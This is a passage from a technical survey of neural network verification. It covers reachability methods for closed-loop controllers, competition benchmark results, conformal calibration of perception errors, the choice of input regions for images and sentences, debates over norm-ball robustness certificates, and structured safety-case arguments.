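Boxes can grow even in a very simple system with no network. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin. A square with sides of length 1 becomes a diamond, and the smallest box around the diamond has sides of length 1.41. If the tool stores that box and rotates it again, the sides grow by another factor of 1.41. They reach 32 times their original length after 10 steps and 1,024 times after 20, although the true set is always a square of the original size.

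Shorter steps make this worse. Over a full turn, which brings the true square back to where it started, eight steps of 45 degrees multiply the box's sides by 16, but 360 steps of one degree multiply them by about 480.

A zonotope follows the rotation exactly because the tool rotates each generator. An ellipsoid also follows it exactly. Enclosing the original square in a disc adds 57% to the area, but the disc does not grow after that.

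Disturbances such as wind also affect real systems. An ellipsoid then loses its advantage, because the tool must fit a new ellipsoid each time it adds the possible disturbances. A zonotope only gains generators, but the tool eventually has to merge some of them by order reduction. If it replaces them with a box, that part of the set starts to wrap again.

### The link between state and action

A natural way to build a closed-loop tool is to connect two existing ones. A network verifier bounds the actions, and a tool for physical systems uses those bounds to compute the next states. The combination can fail badly even if both tools are accurate.

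A simple example is a system whose state x changes to x + u at each step, with a controller that always chooses u = −0.5·x, so the state halves every time. If x starts in [-1, 1], the exact range of u is [-0.5, 0.5]. But a tool that receives only these two ranges must allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, so its range for the next state is [-1.5, 1.5]. After 10 steps, its bound on the size of x is about 58, while the true limit is about 0.001, so the analysis makes a stable system look unstable.

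This is the dependency problem from interval arithmetic, occurring between two tools. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) points out that verifiers which bound each component accurately can give coarse results when engineers chain them this way, because each switch between tools loses the dependencies.

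The toy network from the first section can serve as a controller. Its two inputs are the state, and each step changes x1 to x1 − 0.5·y and leaves x2 unchanged. On the right triangle of the square, y equals 2·x1, so x1 becomes exactly 0. Over the whole square, the new value of x1 lies between −1 and 0.

| How the tool combines state and action | Range of the new x1 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | [-1, 0] | 1 |
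| As two separate ranges | [-2, 1] | 3 |
| Zonotope with shared symbols | [-1.5, 0.5] | 2 |
| Polynomial zonotope with shared symbols | [-1.25, 0.375] | 1.625 |
| Constrained zonotope with shared symbols | [-1.5, 0] | 1.5 |

The separate ranges are loose even though the output range, [0, 2], is exact. They include the pair x1 = −1, y = 2, but the network outputs 2 only when x1 = 1.

### Keeping the link

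The zonotope row uses the formula for y from the section on zonotopes, 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4. Since x1 is e1, the new state is

x1 − 0.5·y = −0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.25·e3 − 0.25·e4

Half of the action's dependence on e1 cancels against the state, but only if the tool treats e1 as the same symbol in both formulas. Trapiello and colleagues therefore give every symbol a permanent number, which their symbolic zonotopes keep as they pass through the network and the physical system. The tool also uses these numbers to identify which inputs contribute most to the final set, and decides where to split the initial region on that basis.

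Kochdumper and colleagues do the same with polynomial zonotopes, and replace the two parallel lines around an unstable ReLU with a parabola and an error band. For the toy network, whose unstable neurons range from −2 to 2, the parabola is (z + 2)²/8 and the band is half as high as the gap between the lines. Adding up the two neurons gives

y ≤ 1 + x1 + 0.25·x1² + 0.25·x2² ≤ 2.5

This is just enough to prove the true claim from the first section without splitting. The case is favourable because this parabola fits best when the neuron's range is symmetric around zero.

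Constrained zonotopes allow a similar approach. In *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2022) note that computing the effects of the state and the action separately, then adding the two sets, gives a conservative result. Their method keeps the state's generators in the same positions in the action's set, so the tool can add matching generators directly. If the physical system is linear and the tool splits the set at every unstable ReLU, the result is exact, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The approximate version keeps a single set and adds four generators and three constraints for each unstable neuron. With 300 unstable neurons at each step, this would add 24,000 generators after 20 steps, unless the tool reduces them.

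A Taylor model stores a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the error. Only the polynomial preserves the link between state and action. With several state variables, the error intervals form a box, which is subject to the wrapping effect. Polynomial zonotopes store this error as a zonotope instead, which Kochdumper and colleagues give as one reason their sets stay tighter.

### The comparison of 2022

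Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method with six other tools on small control tasks. TORA is a cart on a spring that the controller steadies by rotating an arm, and B2 is a small artificial system with two state variables. The table shows some of the times.

| Task and neuron type | Polynomial zonotopes | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 13 s | Sherlock 30 s, JuliaReach 2,040 s |
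| Unicycle, ReLU | 3 s | Sherlock 526 s, JuliaReach 93 s |
| Cruise control, ReLU | 2 s | Sherlock 4 s, JuliaReach 1 s |
| Cruise control, tanh | 2 s | POLAR 312 s, Verisig 2.0 1,512 s, two others failed |
| B2, tanh | failed | POLAR 3 s, three others failed |

They attribute the differences mostly to lost precision. Sherlock and ReachNN* fit one polynomial to the whole network, which is often inaccurate. JuliaReach lost dependencies when it converted Taylor models to zonotopes, and the error intervals in POLAR and Verisig 2.0 grew quickly.

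The times for the other tools came from earlier papers, so they were measured on different computers. Hardware can hardly explain a factor of 150, but it makes the smaller differences in time meaningless.

### Results from 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, now runs the tools on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, following the 2022 method. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output with Taylor models for the physical system. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physical system. The table gives the time in seconds each tool took to verify a task.

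| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | unknown |
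| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |

No representation is best for every problem. Polynomial zonotopes did very well on the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, while CROWN-Reach had to split the initial region into 1,024 parts and took about 100 times as long. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach succeeded by splitting the initial region into 225 parts, and JuliaReach by splitting it into 72. CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds, though more splitting might have changed that result.

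The two navigation controllers show how much training can affect verification time. Both have the same architecture and must steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states, much like the set-based training of Koller and colleagues. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the other, a larger difference than between any two tools on either controller.

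Software can also greatly affect verification time. JuliaReach's time on the ReLU version of TORA fell from 232 seconds in 2025 to 66 seconds in 2026 after its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries, with no change to its representation.

The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes. It verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds and two TORA controllers in 0.04 seconds each, but it assumes that the network updates its action continuously. With continuous updates, the single-pendulum controller violates its specification, whereas the other three tools proved that it meets the specification with updates every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be correct because changing the update timing changes the system.

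### Smaller claims and open tasks

Some proofs cover less than the benchmark requires. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, networks advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply. The specification requires safety for every choice, but the tools analyzed only fixed rules for choosing, because tracking all the choices is difficult. For one initial climb rate, −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and found a collision risk for one who always picks the worst. The system therefore does not meet the specification, although the proof for the middle acceleration is correct.

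JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor from the full initial region, in which six variables each range from −0.4 to 0.4, but it did so from a region one hundredth as wide in each of these variables. CORA verified CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, only after shrinking every side of the initial region to 40% of its length.

No tool verified CartPole from its full initial region. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the sets pass through the network 500 times, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect this high frequency loosens the enclosures. Spacecraft docking also remains unsolved. Its simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable set blows up. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, which limits speed by a nonlinear function of distance.

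These controllers have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than the largest networks in VNN-COMP have. Even a small network is hard to verify in a control loop because the analysis must cover repeated runs of the network and the physics of the system it controls.

Checking a counterexample also takes more work for a control loop than for a network alone. Simulating a continuous system involves numerical errors, so a simulated violation is not quite a proof. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute a narrow reachable set around the failing trajectory to confirm the violation. This showed that the airplane controller and the "more robust" double-pendulum controller violate their specifications.

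### Per step or per trajectory

Conformal methods can help when part of the loop, such as a camera, has no usable equations. But a probability for each step is very different from a probability for the whole trajectory. If a set contains the state with 95% probability at each of 90 steps, and the misses are independent, only about 1% of trajectories stay inside at every step. The share could be higher if the misses are dependent, but the per-step guarantee alone does not establish this.

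One remedy is to divide the allowed failure probability among the steps. For 95% coverage over the whole trajectory, each of the 90 steps can have at most a 0.056% chance of a miss. The guarantee holds however the steps depend on each other, but it needs at least 1,799 calibration trajectories, and the bounds are often very loose.

The alternative is to give each trajectory a single score, such as its largest error at any step. If a new trajectory's score is below the calibrated threshold, all its errors are too. The 19 samples that were enough for an average coverage of 95% in the last section are then enough for trajectories of any length, but each sample must be a complete trajectory.

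### Calibrating a camera's errors

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines such a bound with ordinary reachability. In its Mountain Car experiment, an underpowered car must swing back and forth to get out of a valley. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second chooses the thrust. The car's motion follows a known formula, but nobody has an exact formula for the images.

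They therefore calibrate a bound on the error in the estimated position. The tool Verisig then treats every error within that bound as possible and computes reachable sets with Taylor models. A trajectory whose errors stay within the bound must stay inside these sets, so the sets contain the whole trajectory with at least the probability that the bound holds throughout.

The image network makes larger errors in some parts of the valley than in others. Geng and colleagues divide the positions into regions and calibrate a separate bound for each, scoring each trajectory by its largest error in that region. They split the 5% failure probability among a few regions instead of 90 time steps. They choose the region boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates.

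They simulated 4,000 trajectories with blurred images. They used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds, and 2,000 for testing. The comparison method gives each time step its own bound but also calibrates whole trajectories. The set size in the table is the sum of the widths over all steps.

| Method | Set size | Test coverage | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
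| Four regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Bounds by time step, best version | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller than those from the best comparison method, but verification took more than five times as long. The verifier has to follow both possibilities whenever a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than those from the comparison method.

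The coverage figures are the percentages of trajectories whose errors stayed within the bounds. Values slightly below 95% do not contradict the guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration samples. The image network was not trained on blurred images, so the experiment shows that calibration can account for a change made after training. But the calibration and test images had the same blur, so the guarantee would not extend to fog, or to a new controller that takes the car through different positions.

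### Calibrating without equations of motion

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of a new controller for systems whose equations of motion are unknown. The method fits a linear model to recorded trajectories and uses it to predict each calibration trajectory from its initial state and actions. Each trajectory's score is its largest prediction error at any step, with errors scaled by their typical size. The reachable set at each step is a zonotope containing all the model's predictions, plus a box for the calibrated error.

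This is a PAC guarantee that covers the whole trajectory. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, it requires the usual minimum of 59 calibration trajectories, whether the horizon is five steps or 50. In 1,000 repetitions with 100 calibration trajectories each, fewer than 95% of prediction errors were within the threshold in 3.7% of repetitions for five steps and 3.5% for 50. Both rates are below the 5% that the guarantee allows.

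The main experiment used a linear system with five state variables and random noise. Huang and colleagues calibrated on random actions and then changed the initial states, the controller or both. They compared their method with a simpler one that calibrates a box directly around the observed states. The table gives the share of trajectories that stayed inside the sets at every step.

| Test conditions | Calibrated prediction error | Calibrated states |
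|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100.00% | 97.7% |
| Initial states at the corners of the region | 99.98% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100.00% | 83.0% |
| Corner start and an extreme constant action | 100.00% | 11.3% |

A controller can push the system into states that were rare during calibration, so a box around the calibration states soon fails to contain the new ones. Prediction error comes mostly from noise, which the controller does not affect, so sets based on that error are more reliable. However, they had about six times the volume of the boxes at the last step.

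The original guarantee does not automatically cover the new controllers, because the fitted model is slightly wrong and the effect of its errors depends on the states and actions. Huang and colleagues prove that enlarging the sets suitably restores the guarantee, but this requires a bound on the model's error, and they leave estimating that bound from data to future work. The high coverage under new controllers is therefore an experimental result, and none of the test controllers was a neural network.

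They also compared their calibrated sets with matrix zonotopes, which enclose every linear model consistent with the data. Even with the true noise limits, that method produced sets 2.6 times as large by volume for one kind of noise and 47 million times as large for another. In five dimensions, the second figure corresponds to a factor of about 34 in each direction. Part of the difference arises because matrix zonotopes cover every noise sequence within the limits, while the calibrated sets only have to cover 95% of trajectories. Most of it probably comes from compounding, because the uncertainty about the model multiplies the current set at each step. Between the first and fifth steps, the volume grew by a factor of 3.1 million, compared with 2.2 for the calibrated sets.

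The calibrated sets are designed to include every permitted action at every state, regardless of which action a controller would choose there, so the same sets can be used for many controllers. For a particular network, they therefore include combinations of state and action that the network would never produce, as the two separate ranges did for the toy controller.

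## Choosing the input region

Before running a verifier, an engineer has to choose which inputs the proof will cover. Ideally, these would be exactly the inputs that can arise in conditions where a mistake does harm.

### Missing conditions and impossible inputs

A proof can be irrelevant if the input region leaves out real conditions. Including impossible inputs can also make a useful claim false, which can easily happen with a convenient shape such as a box.

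Suppose both inputs of the toy network depend on one physical quantity t, such as the brightness of a lamp, with x1 = t and x2 = 1 − 2·t for t between 0 and 0.5. The real inputs form a line segment, on which y never exceeds 1. The smallest box around the segment lets x1 range from 0 to 0.5 and x2 from 0 to 1, and at its corner (0.5, 1), y is 1.5. The claim that y is at most 1.2 is therefore true for every real input but false for the box. A complete verifier would correctly report a violation, and a tighter enclosure of the network's outputs over the box could not change that answer.

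The remedy is to make t the input. Then z1 = 1 − t is never negative, and z2 = 3·t − 1 ranges from −1 to 0.5. For these limits, the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(z2) ≤ t, so

y ≤ (1 − t) + t = 1

which is exact. Interval arithmetic still gives 1.5, because it loses the link between the two neurons. The right region helps only if the verifier can keep track of it.

Benchmark designers accept such mismatches for convenience. In one competition benchmark, a network predicts how to run a power grid. The benchmark's designers vary the electrical load around a known workable case. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers acknowledge these variations do not exactly match physical laws.

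### A camera movement as a box

MetaRoom, another benchmark in the competition, tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when a robot's camera moves slightly. The camera either slides along one axis or rotates about another, so a single number describes the movement. The benchmark's designers project a dense three-dimensional scan of the room into images of 32 by 56 pixels with three colour channels, or 5,376 values per image. They record the lowest and highest level of each value during the movement. The verifier receives only the box defined by these ranges.

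The images the camera can take form a curve through this box. When an edge moves across two neighbouring pixels, both may darken together, but the box also contains images in which only one darkens. If all 5,376 values can vary, the box has 2^5376 corners, and almost none of its points correspond to a camera position.

A proof for the box also holds for the camera movement, since the box contains the whole curve. However, a "violated" result does not show that moving the camera would fool the classifier, because the competition accepts any counterexample inside the box, including an image that no camera could take.

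The movements are also extremely small, with rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. If the image spans 60 degrees from side to side, this shifts the picture by about one five-thousandth of a pixel. Larger movements would let more pixels vary over wider ranges, and the box would soon contain images that look nothing like the room. MetaRoom is useful for comparing verifiers, but a real robot's camera will move much further.

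### Regions for sentences

With text, even the meaning of "nearby" is uncertain. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied two classifiers that could act as filters for a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a small network with 30 inputs then classifies the result. Most points in the 30-dimensional space do not correspond to any sentence.

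Casadio and colleagues compared several ways of building regions from the training sentences:

- a small cube around each sentence
- one large box around all the sentences of a class, shrunk to exclude those of the other class
- a box around each cluster of similar sentences
- a box around a sentence and several edited versions of it

The researchers first rotated the data to align its directions of greatest variation with the axes, which makes the boxes smaller. They created the edited versions through changes such as deleting or reordering words in the robot questions and using machine-written rewordings of the medical queries.

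The table gives the average volume of a region, the share of regions that the verifier ERAN proved, and the share of newly generated sentences that fell inside some region. ERAN uses relaxations and is incomplete. Each cube's size is the distance from its centre to a face.

| Region | Robot: volume | Proved | Captured | Medical: volume | Proved | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% | 50.9% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | 37.1% |
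| 250 cluster boxes | 6 × 10⁻²² | 0.4% | – | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.1% | – |
| Cubes, 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 38.5% | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around edits | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.8% | 47.7% | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| Cubes, 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.7% | 2.0% | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.9% | 0.1% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, because they contain almost no sentences besides the one at the centre. The large box contains the most sentences, but the verifier cannot prove anything about it. Comparing the cubes by volume exaggerates the difference between them, because in 30 dimensions a cube 10 times as wide has 10³⁰ times the volume.

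The shape of an input region matters as well as its size. For the robot questions, the boxes around edits are on average less than 1% wider than the cubes of size 0.05, yet they capture 47.7% of the new sentences, compared with 38.5% for the cubes. The complete verifier Marabou verified 11.7% of these boxes and 1.8% of the cubes. For medical queries, the boxes and cubes captured almost the same share of new sentences, but Marabou verified 61.6% of the boxes and 38.0% of the cubes.

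The captured shares count every region, including those that the verifier could not prove, so 47.7% is not the share of new sentences covered by a proof. Most of the new sentences are computer-generated typos and word edits, often of the same kinds that shaped the boxes. Real users may rephrase their questions quite differently.

Training can increase the share of regions proved without changing the regions themselves. Casadio and colleagues used adversarial training that confined each search for adversarial inputs to a box. Marabou then proved 45.1% of the boxes for robot questions and 82.2% for medical queries, while test accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Adding the edited sentences to the training data instead did not help, and for medical queries it reduced the share proved to 38.2%.

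### Convex hulls and zonotopes of sentences

Casadio and colleagues consider the convex hull of the edited sentences the ideal region, but too slow to compute. Building the hull of p points in m dimensions can take about p^(m/2) steps. For the 3,400 robot questions in 30 dimensions, that is 3,400^15 steps, a 53-digit number. A box takes m steps once its limits are known, and a zonotope takes about m·p.

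The large number comes from the computation needed to find the hull's flat sides. For one sentence and a handful of edits, a verifier could avoid that step by describing each point in the hull as a weighted average of the embeddings and treating the weights as inputs, much as star sets do. But the hull might be too tight to be useful. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 30-dimensional space, and the embedding of a new sentence would almost never fall inside it. A box captures new sentences because it includes more than the examples used to build it.

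Zonotopes are a compromise between boxes and hulls. Casadio and colleagues tested zonotopes with the verifier CORA on the network trained with medical rewordings, and ran other verifiers on the boxes.

| Verifier | Region | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | box | 29.1% |
| CORA | zonotope | 55.7% |
| ERAN | box | 57.4% |
| Marabou | box | 82.2% |
| α,β-CROWN | box | 88.4% |

Replacing the box with a zonotope nearly doubled the share CORA proved. Keeping the box but changing the verifier increased the share even more, so most of CORA's failures on boxes came from loose enclosures inside the network rather than impossible inputs. The comparison measures only the share proved, and the tighter zonotopes may capture fewer new sentences.

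A region can also contain real sentences with the wrong meaning. One training sentence asks whether the user is chatting to a human. A language model reworded it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the embedding of this sentence lies in a verified region, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. This is a nuisance in a filter that only triggers a disclosure, but it could let a dangerous request through if the verified class were "safe to answer".

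The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses boxes of this kind, so a tool that scores well on it can verify such boxes. The verifier cannot determine whether the boxes contain the right sentences, which is a question about language.

### Following the physical change

Input regions are easier to define for images than for sentences, because engineers can often write down how a physical change affects each pixel. A uniform brightness change adds the same number to every pixel. If no pixel reaches the limits of its range, the possible images form a line segment, which is a zonotope with one generator. A contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor and adds a second generator. Both changes together need only two generators, however many pixels the image has.

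Suppose a neuron detects an edge by adding ten pixels and subtracting ten others, and a brightness change adds the same amount b, between −β and β, to every pixel. The neuron's value stays the same because the additions and subtractions cancel. A zonotope verifier would reproduce this cancellation, but a pixel box lets each pixel vary independently, so it allows the neuron's value to change by up to 20·β.

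*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes an earlier tool, Semantify-NN, that adds layers to the network that take an angle, shift or colour change as input and produce the altered image. A verifier built for boxes can then work with a few physical parameters.

Rotations and changes of viewpoint are harder because pixel values do not change linearly. As a camera turns past a stop sign, one pixel may go from black to white and then to grey. DeepG, a method from 2019, encloses each pixel's value between two linear functions of the transformation's parameters. For example, if a pixel's value is t² for t between 0 and 1, it lies between the lines t − 0.25 and t. These lines are 0.25 apart, while a box must allow the whole range from 0 to 1 at every t. Since all pixels share the same t, the verifier can also account for how they change together.

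Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend a later version of this idea, by Batten and others, to three-dimensional camera movements. A homography is the formula that relates two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. For a camera that turns sideways by an angle θ, a pixel at horizontal distance s from the image centre shows what was previously at distance

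f · (f·sin θ + s·cos θ) / (f·cos θ − s·sin θ)

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100, a turn of 10 degrees moves the centre of the picture by almost 18 pixels. The method bounds each pixel in four steps:

1. Divide the range of camera movements into parts.
2. Sample the pixel's value in each part and fit lines just above and below the samples.
3. Bound how far the true value could cross a line between samples.
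4. Move the line outwards by that amount.

The third step makes the bounds sound. Suppose the violation is 0.01 at two neighbouring samples, which are 0.01 degrees apart, and cannot change faster than 2 per degree. Between the samples it is at most 0.01 + 2 · 0.01 / 2 = 0.02, so moving the line by 0.02 is enough. The limit on the rate of change must be derived carefully, because the denominator in the formula above can reach zero.

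Durand and colleagues report a speedup of up to 89% over the method of Batten and others, with 7% tighter bounds. They also found systematic weaknesses to camera movement in networks from the competition, and practical vulnerabilities in a classifier that checks whether a runway is visible.

These regions fit camera movement far better than a pixel box, but they depend on assumptions about the scene and the camera. The lens distortion must be known, and if the camera changes position, the surface must be flat and nothing may block the view. A turning camera also brings scenery into view that the original image does not contain. Durand and colleagues fill this gap with black in their stop-sign example, so the edges of the verified images differ from what a real camera would see. They also mention more realistic options.

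### Learned and sampled regions

For changes with no convenient formula, engineers can train a generative network to produce the altered images and attach it to the front of the classifier. One competition benchmark does this for slanted handwritten digits. The verifier works with a ball in the generator's small input space, and the generator turns that ball into a curved set of images. In another benchmark, a generator produces the camera view from an aircraft on a taxiway. Its four inputs, which replace an entire image, are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. The proof then covers only images that the generator can produce, and someone must still show that these resemble the real ones.

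*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) also describes camera changes by their physical parameters, but samples them. It studies a robot arm that chooses its movements from camera images. The input region is a six-dimensional box of camera positions and orientations. The experiment draws one camera pose at random for each of 200 calibration runs and uses the second-largest score as a radius that should contain the change in the robot's actions with 99% probability. Because the poses are sampled, the result does not cover the worst pose in the box. It also does not cover moved objects or different lighting, because the robot and the scene stay fixed in each comparison.

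### The dispute over norm balls

Despite these alternatives, much research on certified robustness still uses norm balls around images. Mangal, Leino and colleagues defended this research in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). Several of their arguments bear on the criticism by Cullen and colleagues (2025) that such certificates do not yet make a deployed model secure.

Their first premise, mentioned under randomized smoothing, is that an already altered input can also receive a certificate. A user therefore cannot tell from a certificate alone whether an attack has taken place.

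Mangal and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. Their model abstains unless it can certify a radius of at least ε around the input it receives. If it answers and the attacker moved the input by at most ε, the original lies within the certified ball, so the classifier assigns both inputs the same class. For example, a classifier might check whether a number is positive, with ε = 0.5. An attacker can change the class of −0.2 by moving it to 0.3, but the certified radius there is only 0.3, so the model abstains. To get a certified wrong answer, the attacker would have to move the input by 0.7, to 0.5.

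The two results are compatible. Mangal and colleagues show that a bounded attack has not changed the answer, while Cullen and colleagues point out that the answer may have been wrong before any attack and that a real attacker may exceed the bound. Mangal and colleagues also acknowledge that abstaining lets an attacker make the system less useful by submitting inputs that fail the check.

Cullen and colleagues next consider the bound itself. A certificate in one norm may not cover changes that are small in another, as with the l2 balls and l∞ cubes discussed earlier. Rotating or shifting an image can change nearly every pixel and move it far outside a ball, although a person would see the same object. Many certified radii are also so small that they exclude some changes a person couldn't see. The significance of a radius also depends on the data set, since a ball of radius 2 around an image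 might contain all the other images in one data set and none in another.

Mangal and colleagues accept that norm balls do not capture everything people regard as similar. They defend norm balls as a minimum requirement, arguing that a model that fails under invisible changes is unsafe whatever else it can withstand. They also argue that nobody can formally define similarity in general, and that using a second network to judge it would not help because an attacker might fool both. Methods developed for norm balls also work for rotations if the ball limits the angle instead of the pixels, as in the geometric methods above.

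The minimum-requirement argument is a persuasive reason to test and certify small balls, but it gives no reason to expect that a model which passes will withstand a change of viewpoint. The weaknesses that Durand and colleagues found suggest that engineers should check this separately. Meeting the requirement can also reduce accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certifiably trained networks described earlier misclassify more than 40% of ordinary images. Mangal and colleagues argue that this trade-off can be avoided if images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, but they concede that a function that avoids it may be hard to learn.

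Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search, so only trusted users should see them. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other defences. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think a false sense of security is likely to outweigh the benefit. This is a judgement about behaviour that cannot be proved from the theorems, and they offer no measurements of how users respond to certificates.

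A norm ball describes the threat well when an attacker can make only small, arbitrary changes to a digital image. Mangal and colleagues show that certified accuracy is then a lower limit on accuracy under any such attack, provided the true label does not change within the ball. For the CNN-7 network with 66% certified accuracy at 2/255, no attack of that size can push accuracy below about 66% on images from the same source. The figure does not apply to a sticker on a road sign or a camera that has slipped in its mount.

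### Partly known probabilities

An ordinary input region specifies which inputs are possible but not how likely each one is. Sometimes an engineer knows something about these likelihoods, but not enough to specify an exact distribution. A *probability box* represents such partial knowledge with two curves, which give lower and upper limits on the probability that a quantity is at most x. Despite the name, it describes a set of distributions, not a set of inputs. A *belief structure* divides the range into intervals and assigns a probability to each, without specifying how that probability is spread within the interval. An *interval belief structure* gives only lower and upper limits on these probabilities.

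Suppose that for the toy network, the probability that x1 exceeds 0.5 is between 5% and 10%, and the same is true of the absolute value of x2. Nothing else is known, including how the two inputs are related. If neither exceeds 0.5, then y is at most 1. The chance that at least one does is no more than 20%, so the probability that y is at most 1 is at least 80%. That probability is also no more than 95%, because y exceeds 1 whenever x1 exceeds 0.5, which happens at least 5% of the time. The available information therefore supports only a range, from 80% to 95%.

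Assuming without evidence that inputs are independent can dangerously underestimate risk. The neuron z1 = x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5 only if both inputs exceed 0.5. This happens at most 1% of the time if the inputs are independent, but it can happen up to 10% of the time if they tend to be high together.

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) carries this kind of reasoning through a whole network. A copula is a function that combines the separate distributions of several quantities into a joint one. The method sets lower and upper limits on the copula, so it can represent anything from complete ignorance of how the quantities depend on each other to exact knowledge of it.

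At each affine layer, the method takes every combination of input intervals and calculates the resulting output interval, along with the smallest and largest probability the combination could have. At a ReLU, it merges all the intervals that reach zero or below. After the last layer, the intervals that lie entirely within the allowed set give a lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and those that touch it give an upper limit. Both limits hold for every distribution that fits the engineer's information.

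The number of combinations grows extremely fast. If an analyst describes each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network with just two intervals, each neuron in the first layer has 32 intervals. The grid that records the dependence among the layer's 50 neurons can then have 32^50 points, a 76-digit number. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave an implementation and better ways of merging intervals to future work.

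For a network with so few inputs, an engineer can do a simpler calculation by dividing the range of flight situations into cells, running an ordinary verifier on each, and finding a lower bound on the total probability of the cells where the property holds. If that bound is 99%, the property holds with at least 99% probability, however the situations are distributed within the cells. The engineer still has to justify the 99% with evidence about real flights.

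## From a verified set to a safety claim

A verifier checks whether a network satisfies a property over an input region, but whoever approves a component needs to know whether it is safe in use. Suppose the toy network controls a pump. Its inputs are two scaled sensor readings, and its output y is the commanded pressure in bar. The pump feeds a hose that bursts above 2.5 bar. A verifier has proved that y is at most 2.5 for every input in the square, and the plant's engineers want to conclude that the pump will not burst the hose.

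### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case sets out such an inference so that others can challenge it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a strict way to build one. A *claim* is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. *Evidence* is a record of an observation, test or analysis. An *argument* explains why the evidence establishes a claim, or why several smaller claims establish a larger one. The case forms a tree, with the safety claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

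A step in the argument is deductive if the smaller claims guarantee the larger one, and inductive if they only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive wherever possible, because an inductive step leaves a gap in which doubts can go unexamined. An engineer closes the gap with a *side claim*, which states what the step assumes and needs evidence of its own. For example, an argument that deals with hazards one by one needs the side claim that the list of hazards is complete.

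A *defeater* is a reason the argument may fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an input that makes the pump command 2.6 bar. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true, as when someone discovers that the verifier analysed last year's weights. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why reviewers raised or dismissed each defeater and what they assumed. One of its examples is a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim, which is the usual problem with verification results.

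### Four premises

The step from "the verifier returned 'holds'" to "the component is safe in this use" becomes deductive with four premises:

1. The input region contains every input that can occur in the stated use.
2. Whenever the output has the proved property, the component does no harm.
3. The result holds for the program that actually runs in the component.
4. The kind of guarantee is strong enough for the claim.

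The list could serve as a theory in the Assurance 2.0 sense. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines a theory as a reusable template for part of an assurance case.

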